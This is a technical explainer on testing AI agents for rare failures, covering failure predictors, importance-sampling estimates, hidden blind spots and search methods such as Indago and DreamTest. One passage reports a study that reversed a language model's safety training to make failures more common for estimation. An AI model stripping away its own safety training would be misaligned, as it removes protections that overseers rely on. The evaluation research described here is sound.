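The last row is based on the assumption that a predictor for language-model agents would take as little compute to train as the humanoid's. It may take more, because it would have to read a task description instead of a list of joint angles. Creating the log could take far more compute than training the predictor, since 200,000 episodes at three minutes each would take about 10,000 GPU-hours.

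A tester who wants many failures can spread the training time over all of them. Finding 100 falls by the median humanoid would take 7,700 hours with random testing but about 11 hours with the predictor, including training, which is nearly 700 times faster.

Testers don't know *p* in advance, so they can't apply the rule exactly. They can start random testing while the predictor trains, because in the 2018 setup training ran on a GPU and the episodes ran on ordinary processors. If the agent fails during that time, they have found a failure without the predictor. For the median humanoid, one processor would complete about 1,700 episodes in 70 minutes, with a 1.5 percent chance that at least one would end in a fall.

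## Can a flawed predictor still yield a correct failure rate?

Guided search favours dangerous conditions, so a tester has to weight its results to estimate the agent's failure rate. Uesato and colleagues used *importance sampling*, which weights each failure to correct for how strongly the sampling favoured its condition.

In the driving example, the final agent crashes on 0.5 percent of sharp tracks and 0.005 percent of ordinary ones, for an overall crash rate of 0.00995 percent. Suppose a tester runs 100,000 episodes, half of them on sharp tracks.

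| | Sharp tracks | Ordinary tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Share in normal use | 1% | 99% |
| Share in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a crash | 1/50 = 0.02 | 99/50 = 1.98 |
| Expected crashes | 250 | 2.5 |
| Weighted crashes | 5 | 4.95 |

The raw crash rate is 0.25 percent, about 25 times too high. The weighted crashes add up to 9.95, and dividing by 100,000 gives the correct 0.00995 percent.

### The weighted estimator

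Let *p_X*(*x*) be the probability density of condition *x* in normal use and *q*(*x*) its density in the test. A failure from *x* receives the weight *w*(*x*) = *p_X*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures, divided by the number of episodes *N*. An episode from *x* fails with probability *f\**(*x*), so its expected contribution to the sum is

∫ *q*(*x*) · [*p_X*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *f\**(*x*) d*x* = ∫ *p_X*(*x*) *f\**(*x*) d*x* = *p*.

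The test density cancels out as long as *q* is above zero wherever the agent can fail. The estimate is then *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals *p*.

Uesato and colleagues chose

*q*(*x*) = *p_X*(*x*) *f*(*x*)^(1/2) / *K*,

where *K* is the average of *f*^(1/2) over the normal distribution. The weight of a failure is then *K*/*f*(*x*)^(1/2). The predictor affects only which conditions the tester runs, so its errors cannot bias the estimate as long as *f* never equals zero. The procedure is as follows:

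1. Draw a condition from the normal distribution and score it.
2. Keep it with probability *f*^(1/2). Otherwise, draw another.
3. Run the agent once from the condition kept. If it fails, add 1/*f*^(1/2) to a running total.
4. After *N* episodes, multiply the total by *K*/*N*.

The tester estimates *K* by scoring many random conditions, which doesn't require running any episodes. A pose with a predicted risk of 0.25 has a one in two chance of being kept, and a pose with a predicted risk of 0.0001 has a one in 100 chance. Pool ranking is far too selective for estimating a failure rate. With pools of 10,000, the tester would practically never run a condition that 1 percent of the others outscore, so a failure from that condition would need an enormous weight.

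### Why the square root?

Sampling in proportion to the risk itself may seem more natural, but it gives a less precise estimate. An episode contributes *w*(*x*) if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. The average square of this contribution is

*S* = ∫ *p_X*(*x*)² *f\**(*x*)/*q*(*x*) d*x*.

The variance of one contribution is *S* − *p*², so the best test density is the one with the smallest *S*. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (∫ *ab*)² ≤ ∫ *a*² · ∫ *b*² for any two functions. Take *a* = *p_X* (*f\**/*q*)^(1/2) and *b* = *q*^(1/2). Then ∫ *a*² is *S*, and ∫ *b*² is 1 because *q* is a density, so

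*S* ≥ (∫ *p_X*(*x*) *f\**(*x*)^(1/2) d*x*)².

The two sides are equal only if *a* is proportional to *b*, which means that *q* is proportional to *p_X* (*f\**)^(1/2).

More generally, suppose a tester with a perfect predictor samples in proportion to *p_X* (*f\**)^*α*. Then *S* is the average of (*f\**)^*α* times the average of (*f\**)^(1−*α*). If every condition carries some risk, this product is the same for *α* = 0 (random testing) and *α* = 1 (sampling in proportion to risk), so sampling in proportion to risk saves nothing over random testing. It concentrates so heavily on dangerous conditions that the few failures elsewhere receive very large weights.

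Even using the square root may not greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. In the driving example, a perfect predictor reduces the episodes needed to estimate the crash rate by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 50 for finding one crash. Half of the crashes happen on ordinary tracks, where the chance of a crash is one in 20,000 whichever track is chosen.

A predictor can reduce the number of tests most when the initial condition fully determines the outcome. Every *f\** is then 0 or 1, taking the square root changes nothing, and a perfect predictor gives every failure the same weight, *p*, with no variance. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) show how chance affects this reduction when testing language models on maths problems. They counted a failure when the majority of several answers to the same problem was wrong, so taking more answers removed more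 of the random mistakes. They used the model's own failures to learn where to sample, without using weaker models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one type of problem, this barely reduced the number of tests with four answers per problem, but reduced it 156-fold with 16.

Real predictors are imperfect, so Uesato and colleagues let the tester replace the exponent 1/2 with another value of *α*. No adjustment is needed if *f* is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because *K* changes to compensate. Changing *α* helps when *f* exaggerates or understates the differences between conditions. For example, if *f* = (*f\**)², *f* is too low, and *α* = 1/4 restores the ideal sampling. If *f* = (*f\**)^(1/2), *f* is too high, and *α* should be 1. Uesato and colleagues suggest a smaller *α* for predictors that underestimate risk and a larger one for those that overestimate it.

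### The savings in 2018

Uesato and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of three of the true failure rate. They established the true rates with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. They repeated the weighted and random estimates many times to see how many episodes each method needed to be correct 95 percent of the time.

| | Random episodes | Weighted episodes | Saving factor | Median saving factor in failure search |
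|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14.7 | 198 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 | 3,100 |

For the humanoid, random testing took more episodes than training the agent, while the weighted estimate took about a twentieth as many as training. But a factor of three is a loose standard. An agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes falls only four or five times in 510,000.

The researchers also used weighted estimates to choose among 50 checkpoints of the humanoid. Random testing, which recorded no falls for 36 of them, still had not identified the best ones after 500,000 episodes. The weighted estimates quickly eliminated the weak checkpoints and led to a choice more than three times as reliable. This figure is conservative because the researchers assumed a failure rate of one in 160,000 for the two checkpoints with no recorded falls.

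### A blind spot

Uesato and colleagues argue that their results also demonstrate good *coverage*, meaning that the weighted test samples all kinds of failure. They reason that if the test badly undersampled one kind, those failures would have huge weights and greatly increase the variance. But a tester can see this increase only if at least one such failure occurs during the test.

Suppose the agent fails only in two regions, A and B, and the predictor identifies only A. The true failure rate is 0.0002, half of it from each region.

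| | Region A | Region B | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conditions | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| True risk | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Predicted risk | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Share of weighted test | 50.3% | 0.5% | 49.2% |
| Weight of a failure | 0.0199 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 episodes | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |

About 95 percent of tests with 1,000 episodes include no failure from B, and their estimates are typically around 5 × 0.0199/1,000 = 0.0001, half the true rate. In nearly all the others, a single failure from B adds 0.002, making the estimate about ten times the true rate. The average estimate over all tests equals the true rate, though hardly any single estimate does.

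The usual checks do not reveal the problem. With five failures from A, the standard error is 0.000045, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.00001 to 0.00019, which just excludes the true rate. The estimated variance is about 100 times smaller than that of random testing, but the true variance is about the same.

Running more episodes narrows the interval before it corrects the estimate. With 10,000 episodes, 60 percent of tests still include no failure from B, and those tests typically give an interval of 0.00007 to 0.00013. It takes about 60,000 weighted episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure from B, twice as many as with random testing.

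This predictor would still meet the researchers' 2018 standard, because with 10,000 episodes about 98 percent of the estimates are within a factor of three of the truth. The 2018 results do rule out a blind spot that contains more than two thirds of the failure rate, since most estimates would then be too low to count as correct. The researchers also found large savings with factors stricter and looser than three.

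Blind spots can also distort the choice among checkpoints. A checkpoint that fails mostly in B will look unusually reliable, and choosing the lowest estimate favours such checkpoints. The ranking stays correct if B accounts for the same share of every checkpoint's failures. Uesato and colleagues could check their choice against the random episodes, but running these is normally impractical for a tester.

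### Later work on hidden underestimation

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved that this kind of error can stay hidden. In the paper's setting, *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails at both extremes. Suppose it fails above 4 or below −3, which has a probability of 0.00138. A tester who knows only about the upper region might sample from a normal distribution centred on 4. The estimate will settle near 0.00003, about 44 times too low, because a value below −3 would turn up only once in hundreds of billions of samples.

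The longer version of this work, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), explains that when a sampler misses a failure region, the results look the same as if that region did not exist. In one of the 2020 experiments, a sampler that found only one of two failure regions underestimated the failure probability by about 50 percent, although its reported relative error was below 5 percent. A more flexible sampler that could represent both regions was accurate.

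A small measured variance is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the estimate is accurate. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that the estimate will probably pass a test based on this variance by a certain sample size, even if an accurate estimate needs a far larger sample. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, show that a poorly chosen sampler with too few samples estimates the probability of a smaller event than the intended one. In the example above, that smaller event is a failure in region A.

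Some omissions are harmless, since missing a region that contains 1 percent of the failures lowers the estimate by only 1 percent. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues on related grounds that the standard variance requirements can be too strict, but also warns of underestimation.

Language models have the same problem, which Yang and colleagues call *under-coverage*. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, made coding failures more common by reversing the effect of a model's safety training, then weighted the observed failures. This worked well for short expressions that could fail in only one way. For longer functions, the altered model sometimes missed some kinds of failure, and some weighted estimates were far off. Extrapolating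 from the altered model's failure rate avoided these large errors.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied a learned failure predictor to a real robot that puts a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11.15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 6.2 to 16.7 percent. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the recorded trials, so it cannot account for kinds of failure that did not occur in those trials. They note that it also ignores uncertainty in the predictor.

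They also report the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It was 12.4 for the 50 trials, so a few trials carried much of the total weight. A low value is a useful warning, but coverage can be poor even when the value looks healthy, as in the example with regions A and B, where it is about 508 out of 1,000.

Kim and colleagues checked their intervals against reference failure rates calculated from a billion resampled results. They reported savings only for settings in which 98 to 100 percent of the intervals contained the reference rate, and most of those savings were more than twofold. A tester who does not already know the failure rate cannot select settings this way.

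### Safeguards

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that underestimated risks can make the weighted estimate too low. They argue that random testing would often find no failures on the same budget, and that three features of their approach reduce the danger.

The first is the pseudocount in the humanoid predictor, which raises the predicted risk of unfamiliar poses towards one half. If region B were unfamiliar and scored 0.5, it would receive 78 percent of the weighted episodes, and the blind spot would disappear. But a log of 200,000 episodes from the normal distribution would contain about 2,000 from B, so B would be familiar. Its score would stay low if the weaker agents passed nearly all of those episodes.

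Second, a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk. This helps only if the weaker agents failed in B often enough to raise B's score relative to A's.

The third safeguard is to run random and weighted tests in parallel. The tester uses the random estimate if random testing finds at least several failures, and the weighted estimate otherwise. Even with a bad predictor, this never takes more than twice as many episodes as random testing alone, but it may not reveal the blind spot in time. In the example, 1,000 random episodes have only a 10 percent chance of including a failure from B. If one occurs, its very low predicted risk is direct evidence that the predictor has missed something.

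| Sampling method, 1,000 episodes | Expected failures in A | Expected failures in B | Chance of missing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Weighted | 5 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Half weighted, half random | 2.6 | 0.08 | 93% |
| Weighted, with B scored as unfamiliar | 1.1 | 7.8 | 0.04% |

Mixing random and guided draws in a single test, as in the third row, limits the weights. If a fraction *r* of the draws are random, no weight can exceed 1/*r*. Dietrich and colleagues used this limit to derive an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence, 1 − *β*, however bad the predictor is:

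estimate + (2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*N*)^(1/2) + 7 ln(2/*β*)/(3*r*(*N* − 1)),

where *V* is the measured variance of the weighted outcomes. The last term allows for failures that the test has not seen. With 1,000 episodes, half of them random, the bound in the example is typically about 1.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. It is valid but nearly 90 times the true rate, and 1,000 random episodes without a failure would give a tighter limit of 0.3 percent. Bringing the last term down to the true rate takes about 86,000 episodes.

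The bound is more useful with an accurate predictor and many tests. For the braking car, where the learned failure region was accurate, Dietrich and colleagues found that their bound approached the true rate much faster than the bound from random testing. For a simulated quadrotor, the region missed some failures, so they took only 15 percent of the draws from it. With a million tests, their bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from random testing and a true rate of about 0.0137.

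*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) instead spreads the sampler's draws more widely. In a test with three failure regions, a narrow sampler missed the third and gave a biased estimate. A sampler that drew extreme conditions more often was more likely to find that region.

Arief and colleagues avoid the problem of unseen failures by assuming that danger increases in a known direction. If a system fails under one condition, it must also fail under any condition that is more extreme in every respect. Passing a test therefore means the system is also safe under any condition that is milder in every respect. Their method estimates the total probability of all conditions not shown to be safe, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate. In a car-following simulation, about 1,000 runs were enough to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100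 million. The assumption is reasonable for how hard the car in front brakes, but harder to justify for a humanoid's pose, which has no obvious order from mild to extreme.

Without such an assumption, testers can still use the episodes that passed. In the example, about 497 of the 1,000 weighted episodes start outside region A, and typically all of them pass. The predictor gives all conditions outside A the same score, so these episodes are an ordinary random sample of those conditions. From them, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate outside A is below 3/497, or 0.6 percent. That limit is about 30 times the upper end of the interval calculated from the failures alone.

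## Does searching against the predictor beat ranking random candidates?

Pool ranking can only choose among conditions drawn at random, so even a good predictor doesn't help if none of them is dangerous. A search can instead change the conditions to raise their predicted risk. Biagiola and Tonella built such searches into Indago, and the best of them found more failures than pool ranking in all three domains they tested. Most of the advantage came from starting from failures already recorded in the training log. Searches that started from random conditions rarely beat ranking.

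### Climbing the predicted risk

One of the three agents parks a car in a lot with 20 spaces. It fails if it hits a parked vehicle or runs out of time. The initial condition has four parts, and Biagiola and Tonella use this one as an example of a failure during training:

| Target space | Heading (fraction of a full turn) | Occupied spaces | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19 | (0, 0) |

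The final agent may have learned to park here, even with a car in the neighbouring space 19. But the manoeuvre may still be difficult for it, so a small change, such as turning the car to face the opposite way (a heading of 0.5), could make it fail again.

*Hill climbing* looks for such changes step by step:

1. Make several altered copies of the current condition, allowing only valid changes. The target space must stay empty, for example.
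2. Score the copies with the predictor.
3. Continue from the copy with the highest score, or keep the current condition if no copy scores higher.
4. When the time is up, run the agent from the condition reached.

The simplest version alters a part chosen at random. Indago can also use the *gradient* of the predictor, which measures how quickly the predicted risk changes with each input. If the risk changes fastest with the heading, and rises as the heading increases, Indago increases the heading. Biagiola and Tonella call this a *saliency* mutation. The predictor is a neural network, so calculating the gradient takes little more computation than calculating the score.

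The *genetic algorithm* improves a whole population of conditions at once. In each round it selects high-scoring parents, sometimes swaps parts between them, alters the offspring and keeps the best. Suppose it pairs the condition above with one that has target space 15, heading 0.5, cars in spaces 1, 3 and 9, and starting position (−1, 4). Swapping everything after the target space produces two new conditions:

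| Target space | Heading | Occupied spaces | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1, 3, 9 | (−1, 4) |
| 15 | 0.0 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19 | (0, 0) |

Both searches can start from random conditions or from logged failures, which Biagiola and Tonella call *seeds*. They left out failures from the first 30 percent of training.

A search can reach much higher scores than ranking random conditions when each condition consists of many numbers. The humanoid in these experiments starts from a pose and a set of velocities described by 47 numbers. Suppose the score is the sum of these numbers, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the highest possible score is 47. The scores of random conditions have a standard deviation of (47/3)^(1/2), or about 4. The best of 10,000 random conditions typically scores about 15, and the best of a million about 19. Hill climbing can approach 47 by pushing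 the numbers towards their upper limits one after another.

As with very large pools, the danger is ending up at conditions that the predictor badly overrates.

### How good the predictors were

Indago's predictors had much less training data than those of Uesato and colleagues, who used 150,000 to 200,000 episodes. Biagiola and Tonella measured precision and recall on a held-out tenth of the log.

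| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged episodes | 8,789 | 6,965 | 11,274 |
| Failures after the first 30% of training | 206 | 270 | 194 |
| Precision | 24% | 62% | 25% |
| Recall | 17% | 48% | 12% |

The predictor missed 83 percent of the failures, and about three quarters of the parking conditions it flagged had ended in success. Low recall does little harm in failure search, because testers don't need to find every failure. Biagiola and Tonella therefore chose the most precise predictors among those with at least 10 percent recall. Low precision wastes runs, but even one failure in four runs would be far better than random testing, which found about one in 100.

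A search also depends mainly on comparing similar conditions. If the predictor overestimates the risk of every condition with a car in space 19 by the same amount, it can still identify the most dangerous heading when that space is occupied.

Two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology suggest that precision on the log is a poor guide to how many failures a search will find. Both paired Indago's genetic algorithm with other predictors for the parking agent. Van den Wildenberg (2025), in *Surrogate Reloaded*, used a recurrent network with a precision of 11.5 percent, less than half that of Indago's predictor. The search still found slightly more failures, in 34.6 percent of tests compared with 30 percent. Ramai (2025), in *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a model built from decision trees. Its precision was 44 percent, compared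 with 10 percent for Indago's network in the same evaluation, but the number of failures rose only from 15.0 to 17.7.

One likely reason is that precision covers every condition the predictor flags, while a search runs only the highest-scoring ones. The held-out episodes also came from all of training except the first 5 percent, so they mostly test how well the predictor recognises failures of weaker agents.

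### Failures found in the three domains

Biagiola and Tonella had each method propose 100 conditions and repeated this ten times. Every guided method had 5 seconds to choose each condition for parking and the humanoid, and 30 seconds for driving. Ramai puts a typical parking test at about 40 seconds, so the search adds relatively little time to each parking test.

The humanoid and driving simulators are partly random, so in these domains the researchers ran the agent ten times from each condition and counted the condition as a failure only if more than half of the runs failed. The table gives the average number of failing conditions among the 100.

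| Method | Starting point | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool ranking | | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | Random | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Hill climbing | Logged failures | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Hill climbing with gradients | Random | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing with gradients | Logged failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | Random | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Genetic algorithm | Logged failures | 11 | 2 | 22 |
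| Genetic algorithm with gradients | Random | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm with gradients | Logged failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing with gradients and logged failures, and report that it finds 50 percent more failures than ranking, an average of about nine versus about six over the three domains. In the parking domain, the two methods tied at 13.

Searches that started from random conditions found 4 to 8 failures in parking, compared with 13 for ranking. In driving, the two methods did about equally well. The searches may have stopped at conditions where no small change raised the predicted chance of failure, or moved towards conditions where the network's prediction was too high. The published counts are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

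Starting the search from logged failures made a much larger difference. It raised the number of driving failures found by the genetic algorithm with gradients from 5 to 42. Pool ranking did not directly use the logged failures, so the comparison tests the effect of this extra information as well as the search. In parking, replaying the logged failures produced 31 failures, more than any search did.

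Some of the failures that a seeded search finds may not be new. Hill climbing returns the logged failure unchanged if no altered copy scores higher, and the genetic algorithm can also keep a seed that scores well. When Xu and colleagues used their own predictor and counted only new failures, hill climbing still beat ranking in parking, finding 14.5 failures in 50 tests compared with 6.6. In driving, however, ranking beat the genetic algorithm by 12.2 to 3.8.

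Whether search beats ranking also depends on the form of the conditions. Biagiola and Tonella argue that ranking works well in parking because most parts of a condition have only a few possible values and almost any combination is valid. In driving, a track must not cross itself and must have at least three curves, so generating valid tracks at random takes longer than altering an existing one.

### Could the agent have passed?

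A search that keeps making conditions harder might end up with impossible ones, such as a parking space that no driver could enter, and we would learn nothing about the agent from failures there. Indago's validity rules exclude the obvious cases. Biagiola and Tonella checked the rest by resuming each agent's training on all the failing conditions that any method had found. In every domain, the agent learned to succeed in those conditions.

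The failures were therefore weaknesses that more training could fix. The check does not show how often the agent would encounter these conditions in normal use.

### Why ranking gained so little on the humanoid

In 2018, pool ranking reduced the testing needed to find a fall by a factor of about 3,000, but here it found an average of one failing condition in 100, the same as random testing. Rounding may hide a small gain, since a reported average of 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. Biagiola and Tonella state that ranking found significantly more failures than random testing in all three domains. Even so, ranking reduced the testing needed by a factor of at most about three, while a perfect predictor could have reduced it by a factor of up to about 100 at this failure rate.

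The tasks were different. The 2018 humanoid had to stay standing from a large collection of recorded poses, some presumably much harder than others. Biagiola and Tonella's humanoid had to walk for 300 steps, and each of its 47 starting values was within 0.03 of a fixed reference. Because these starting conditions are so similar, the risk of failure may vary less between them, which would leave less variation for a predictor to detect.

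The log was also about 30 times smaller, with only 270 failures from which to learn how 47 numbers affect the risk. Some of those failures may be misleading, because the agent's performance dropped for a while after the initial phase of training. Indago's predictor has no description of the agent, so it cannot distinguish failures in this weaker period from those of a nearly finished agent. That may be why its precision fell from 62 percent on the log to about 1 percent on the final agent.

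The stricter definition of failure also contributed. If the humanoid falls from a pose 30 percent of the time, a single run has a 30 percent chance of revealing it, but the chance that more than half of ten runs end in a fall is only about 5 percent. Ranking may have found many moderately dangerous poses that did not count as failures.

Later results suggest that ranking can work on this task. Xu and colleagues used a larger humanoid log, with 12,000 episodes and 836 failures, and counted single falls as failures. Ranking with the same type of network as Indago's found 11.6 new failures in 50 tests, while random testing found at most four. Both the log and the definition of failure changed, so it is unclear which mattered more.

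### More failures or more kinds of failure?

A tester who wants to repair an agent gains little from finding the same crash 40 times. Biagiola and Tonella therefore also measured variety. They pooled the failures from all methods and grouped similar ones into *k* clusters, once by initial condition and once by what the agent did, such as the path of the car. *Coverage* is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. *Entropy* measures how evenly its failures are spread:

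entropy = −Σ *η_i* log *η_i* / log *k*,

where *η_i* is the share of the method's failures in cluster *i*. It is 0 if all failures fall in one cluster and 100 percent if every cluster has the same number. With two clusters, 40 failures split 39 to 1 have full coverage but an entropy of only 17 percent.

| Domain and method | Failures | Coverage, conditions | Entropy, conditions | Coverage, behaviour | Entropy, behaviour |
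|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, ranking | 13 | 50% | 0% | 41% | 23% |
| Parking, hill climbing | 13 | 100% | 93% | 66% | 59% |
| Parking, genetic | 27 | 55% | 2% | 52% | 29% |
| Humanoid, ranking | 1 | 15% | 13% | 25% | 0% |
| Humanoid, hill climbing | 3 | 57% | 56% | 80% | 54% |
| Humanoid, genetic | 4 | 38% | 25% | 75% | 44% |
| Driving, ranking | 5 | 80% | 55% | 75% | 38% |
| Driving, hill climbing | 11 | 100% | 84% | 100% | 87% |
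| Driving, genetic | 42 | 100% | 98% | 70% | 13% |

Both searches in the table use gradients and logged failures. In the parking task, hill climbing and ranking found the same number of failures, but nearly all the failures that ranking found started from similar conditions. The genetic algorithm found twice as many failures, with hardly more variety.

The driving results show why it helps to measure the diversity of both conditions and behaviour. The genetic algorithm found 42 failing tracks with very different shapes (98 percent entropy), but the car failed in a similar way on nearly all of them. Hill climbing found only 11 failures, but they were spread much more evenly across the kinds of behaviour.

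Hill climbing changes one seed at a time and tends to stay near it, so different seeds lead to different failures. Biagiola and Tonella add that the seeds are varied because they come from different stages of the agent's training. The genetic algorithm compares many conditions and favours the highest-scoring ones, so repeated searches can end up in the same region. Its objective doesn't penalise repetition, so it could propose almost the same condition 100 times.

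The measures are fairly coarse. The researchers added clusters only if this clearly improved the grouping, so two different faults can end up in one cluster. In parking, ranking's 50 percent coverage and zero entropy are consistent with there being only two clusters of conditions. Coverage also tends to rise with the number of failures found, which disadvantages a method that finds only one.

### Rewarding variety during the search

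*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extended Indago to look for conditions that are both dangerous and varied. The resulting tool, Indago-Nexus, keeps an archive of the conditions it has already selected. It scores each new candidate separately on predicted risk and distance from the archive. The distance depends only on the initial conditions, so calculating it requires no test runs.

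Suppose the search has produced four candidates, with distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Candidate | Predicted risk | Distance from archive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.50 |

B is better than D on both scores, so D drops out. A, B and C form the *Pareto front*, the candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores. Indago-Nexus can select either A, which has the highest risk, or B, the *knee point*, where gaining a little on one score would mean losing a lot on the other.

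The search starts from logged failures and uses gradients to choose changes, as Indago does. It evolves 50 conditions for up to 50 generations and stops early if the Pareto front no longer improves. It then adds one condition to the archive and starts again. Conditions similar to the new one now get a lower distance score, which pushes the next search elsewhere. The agent runs only from the conditions in the finished archive.

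Bartlett and colleagues compared the version that selects the knee point with Indago's genetic algorithm. They used Indago's original predictors and the same three domains, and ran each method 50 times. They counted one *unique failure* for each cluster of similar behaviour in which the method found at least one failure. The table gives medians.

| | Indago-Nexus | Indago, genetic |
|---|---|---|
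| Parking, all failures | 10 | 14.5 |
| Parking, unique failures | 7 | 5 |
| Parking, entropy of conditions | 64% | 0% |
| Parking, entropy of behaviour | 62% | 49% |
| Humanoid, all failures | 1 | 2 |
| Humanoid, unique failures | 1 | 1 |
| Driving, unique failures | 5.5 | 3 |
| Driving, entropy of conditions | 57% | 62% |
| Driving, entropy of behaviour | 72% | 34% |

In parking, the tester finds about a third fewer failures but 40 percent more kinds of failure, which is usually better for repairing the agent. The gain in kinds is larger in driving, at 83 percent, but less certain. The interquartile range across the 50 driving runs was six unique failures, which is more than the median number found.

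It is also unclear whether the diversity objective caused the driving gain. Bartlett and colleagues tested eight versions of Indago-Nexus and concluded that selecting the knee point consistently gives more variety. Their parking results support this: selecting the knee point found about seven unique failures, while selecting the highest risk found three or four. But in driving, selecting the highest risk found 6, slightly more than the 5 or 5.5 found by selecting the knee point. Other changes to the search may therefore account for part of the improvement over Indago.

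The extra objective did not help on the humanoid. Two of the eight versions have no reported results there, and the others typically found one or two failures of a single kind. When failing conditions are this hard to find, moving away from the few already found may only lead the search to safe conditions. The predictor also has to predict failures in the new regions, and a log with 270 failures may have too few examples for that.

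Bartlett and colleagues also report that Indago-Nexus reached its first failure 18 to 67 percent sooner than Indago. But Indago's times probably reflect mainly the fixed time it spends searching before each test, which Indago-Nexus can cut short. Indago's times hardly varied between runs. On the humanoid, the middle half of its 50 runs differed by only 0.01 around a median of 150.5. A typical run found just two failures, so the times should have varied far more if chance determined when the first one appeared.

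According to Xu and colleagues, a later version of Indago-Nexus, posted in May 2026, compared five types of predictor on the same three agents and found that the best type varies by domain.

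## Does it help to predict how the episode unfolds?

The predictors described so far learn only from the initial condition of each logged episode and whether the agent failed, which leaves out most of what happened. For example, the 2018 humanoid could sink until its head was 0.75 metres above the ground, within 5 centimetres of a fall, and then recover. That episode counted as a pass, just like one in which it never wobbled.

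A predictor can use this missing information by learning how close each episode came to failure or by learning to simulate the episode step by step. Xu and colleagues built DreamTest, a predictor that simulates episodes. With the same number of test runs, it found 29 percent more new failures than the best alternative for a parking agent and 79 percent more for a driving agent. It found 22 percent more for a humanoid, but that gain could be due to chance.

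### Learning from near misses

A *severity target* replaces the pass/fail label with a number that measures how close the episode came to failure. Biagiola and Tonella chose a measure for each of their agents and rescaled it to run from 0 (failure) to 1. For example, if a car leaves the road 4 metres from the centre, an episode in which it strayed at most 3 metres might get 0.25. They trained the predictor to estimate this number by minimising squared error, and the search looks for conditions with low estimates. Few episodes come close to failure, so the researchers gave rare values extra weight in training.

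They tried this on agents whose logs contained few useful failures. They trained the agents under easier conditions, for example without parked cars. Discarding the first 30 percent of each log left 17 parking failures and 13 driving failures. The humanoid's log still had 318, but replaying them produced no more failures than random testing did. Both predictors guided the same hill-climbing search, starting from random conditions. The table gives the average number of failures in 100 tests.

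| Agent | Severity measure | Random testing | Pass/fail predictor | Severity predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Length of the episode | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Humanoid | Smallest distance between the height of the abdomen and the limits that define a fall | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Driving | Largest distance from the centre of the road | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Near misses helped greatly for the humanoid and the car. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that they didn't help with parking because episode length is only an indirect measure. A long episode may mean that the car started far from its space. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) tested a simulated automatic braking system and also found that the choice of safety measure affected how well their sampler learned to reach likely failures.

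Even a direct measure can rank conditions in the wrong order. Suppose that on track A the car always strays 3.2 metres from the centre but never leaves the road, which gives a severity of 0.2 (lower is worse). On track B it usually stays exactly in the centre but leaves the road in 5 percent of episodes, so its average severity is 0.95. A tester using a perfect severity predictor would choose track A, where the car never fails.

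The advantage disappeared when there were more failures to learn from. On the logs Xu and colleagues used, which contained 132 to 836 failures, a severity predictor ranked conditions slightly worse than a pass/fail network in all three domains. Severity targets therefore seem most useful when the log has few failures or outdated ones.

### Simulating the episode

A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts the next state from a state and an action. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes systems that use world models to rank different robot controllers, or checkpoints of the same controller, without running them. DreamTest instead keeps the agent fixed and ranks initial conditions.

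It learns from the observations, actions and rewards that the training log records at every step. To score a new condition, it generates an imagined episode:

1. A network converts the condition into a starting state, which consists of a memory *h* and a randomly drawn part *z*.
2. Another network predicts the agent's next action from the state, such as how far to steer. It has learned to copy the logged actions, so scoring a condition requires neither the real agent nor the simulator.
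3. A recurrent network updates the memory from the previous state, the predicted action and the initial condition, and the model draws a new *z*. Supplying the condition at every step keeps the shape of the road available when the imagined car reaches a bend.
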